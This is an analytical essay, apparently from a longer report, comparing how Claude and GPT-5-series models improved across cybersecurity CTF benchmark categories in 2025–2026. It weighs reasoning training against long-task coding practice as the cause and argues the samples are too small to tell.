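Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on 37 Cybench challenges and 23 private ones developed with Irregular, and found gains in almost all categories of both sets. On the private set, the gains were mostly in medium and hard challenges, and were most notable in cryptography, which had been a weak category. This is some evidence for the reasoning explanation, especially since Anthropic's targeted security work on the model had concentrated on other skills.

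However, cryptography also had the most room for improvement. The 23 private challenges could cover as many as seven categories, which would average about three per category. Anthropic refers to "the Crypto challenge" in the singular, so the most notable gain may have come from a single challenge.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* likewise reports improvement across nearly all categories and difficulty levels. It also describes a weakness that could affect any category. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes identified several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them, because it had low confidence in them or had too many options to choose from.

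Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described the previous generation's progress in similarly general terms, reporting that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when something failed. That would help with cryptography challenges as well as web challenges.

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's gain to general improvements in coding and long-horizon reasoning. But it had used almost the same words for Claude 4, including a remark that a Claude model had solved an unassisted network challenge for the first time. That can't have been true of both generations, so Anthropic probably copied the passage, and its explanation is weak evidence about Opus 4.5 in particular.

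### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's Professional CTF set covers five categories, but OpenAI reports only total scores for GPT-5 (27%) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (76%). Nobody outside the company can therefore break down this rise, the largest of 2025, by category.

The size of the total gain limits how narrow the improvement could have been, because a category cannot add more points than its share of the set. If the five categories were equally large, any two could add at most 40 points, so a 49-point rise would require gains in at least three. If the set had the same mix as Cybench or NYU CTF Bench, web and binary exploitation together could have added at most 25 or 27 points. Cryptography and reverse engineering could have added 49 points by themselves, but only if the models had gone from solving almost none of those challenges to almost all of them. Unless OpenAI's set has a very unusual mix, the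 improvement was fairly broad.

Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models do give separate results, although for different types of challenge. These are the average success rates:

| Type of challenge | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 29% | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | 29% | 35% | 41% | 83% |
| Evasion | 51% | 51% | 43% | 73% |

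From o3 to GPT-5.2, scores rose by 71 points in network attacks, 54 in vulnerability work and 22 in evasion. Network attacks take many steps, so this order seems to support practice with tools as the cause. The turn limit could also explain it, because most of the rise came with GPT-5.2, which Irregular allowed far more turns than GPT-5. A higher limit should help most with the longest challenges, however the model was trained.

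The coding models also did not do especially well in network attacks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 12 points lower than GPT-5 there and 6 points higher in vulnerability work, although it might have done better with full use of compaction. Irregular later measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 79% in network attacks and 80% in vulnerability work, both below the general GPT-5.2. If extra coding practice mainly improved performance on long, multi-step attacks, the Codex models should have had their clearest lead in network attacks.

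These results cannot show whether cryptography improved more than binary exploitation, because Irregular counts both as vulnerability work. Scores for more recent models cannot show differences between the types either, because Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved every challenge of all three.

Models still fail some longer tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 multi-stage attack scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex had solved none in tests of this type. Models have become better at combining techniques into a complete attack, but this could come from better planning as well as more reliable action.

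The Palisade study of GPT-5 in live competitions gives even less detail. Reworr and colleagues name the category of only three of the ten challenges GPT-5 solved. Two were in cryptography and one was in systems and reverse engineering. They do not list the challenges GPT-5 failed to solve, so we cannot calculate a success rate for any category.

Having two of the three case studies in cryptography is weak evidence of particular strength in that category. If we drew three challenges at random from NYU CTF Bench, at least two would be in cryptography about 17% of the time, and for Cybench the figure is 35%. Cryptography challenges may also have been favored because a clever piece of mathematics makes a better case study than a long search through a website.

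### Where agents still fail

In an April 2026 study using ten virtual machines, Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave agents partial credit. They divided each challenge into milestones taken from a published solution, such as recovering a password or gaining initial access, and measured the share that each agent reached. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did best with 35%, followed by MiniMax-M1 with 22%.

Average completion across all ten models ranged from 24.6% on the easiest challenge, Whitedoor, to 10.1% on the hardest, Fuzzz. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that agents do best on the familiar pattern of breaking into a website and then gaining administrator rights, and worst when they have to find something unusual, such as a login key hidden behind a long series of directory names.

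The scores only partly fit this conclusion. The five familiar challenges, which combine web exploitation with gaining higher privileges, average 20.2% completion, compared with 15.5% for the other five. But two of the familiar ones, HelpDesk and Nexus, scored lower than three of the other five. With so few challenges, one or two unusually hard machines could account for the difference. The study also has no cryptography category and tested all the models at about the same time, so it shows where agents fail but not which skills improved during 2025.

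Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives a better idea of how far the rise had spread by comparing the 2025 and 2026 contests at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. Only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 teams did so in 2026, when at least 25 teams solved each challenge. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could solve everything except a few puzzles that required research in public sources.

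The agents solved difficult binary exploitation problems that, in the author's view, would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier. This is useful evidence about a category that Cybench barely covers, but it does not favour the coding explanation, because the agents' models had also had reasoning training and the agents solved cryptography challenges just as completely.

### A general rise

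A convincing comparison between categories would need far more challenges than these tests contain. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt n cryptography challenges and n binary exploitation challenges, and we want to know which category improved more. We have to compare four success rates, each with a sampling variance of at most 0.25/n. If we treat the four as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is at most

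$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 16 challenges per category, the standard error could be as large as 25 points. Detecting a 20-point difference at two standard errors might take 100 challenges per category. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because both models attempt the same challenges and tend to fail the same ones, but Anthropic's largest category had only 22.

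The published results look like a general rise across categories and don't clearly favor either explanation. Sonnet 4.5's progress in cryptography is slight evidence for reasoning training, and the large gains in network attacks are slight evidence for practice with long tasks, but a few challenges or a change in the test could have produced either result. We would also expect a general rise if both kinds of training had helped. A narrow cause, such as training on one type of CTF puzzle, fits the results less well because it should have left the other categories behind.
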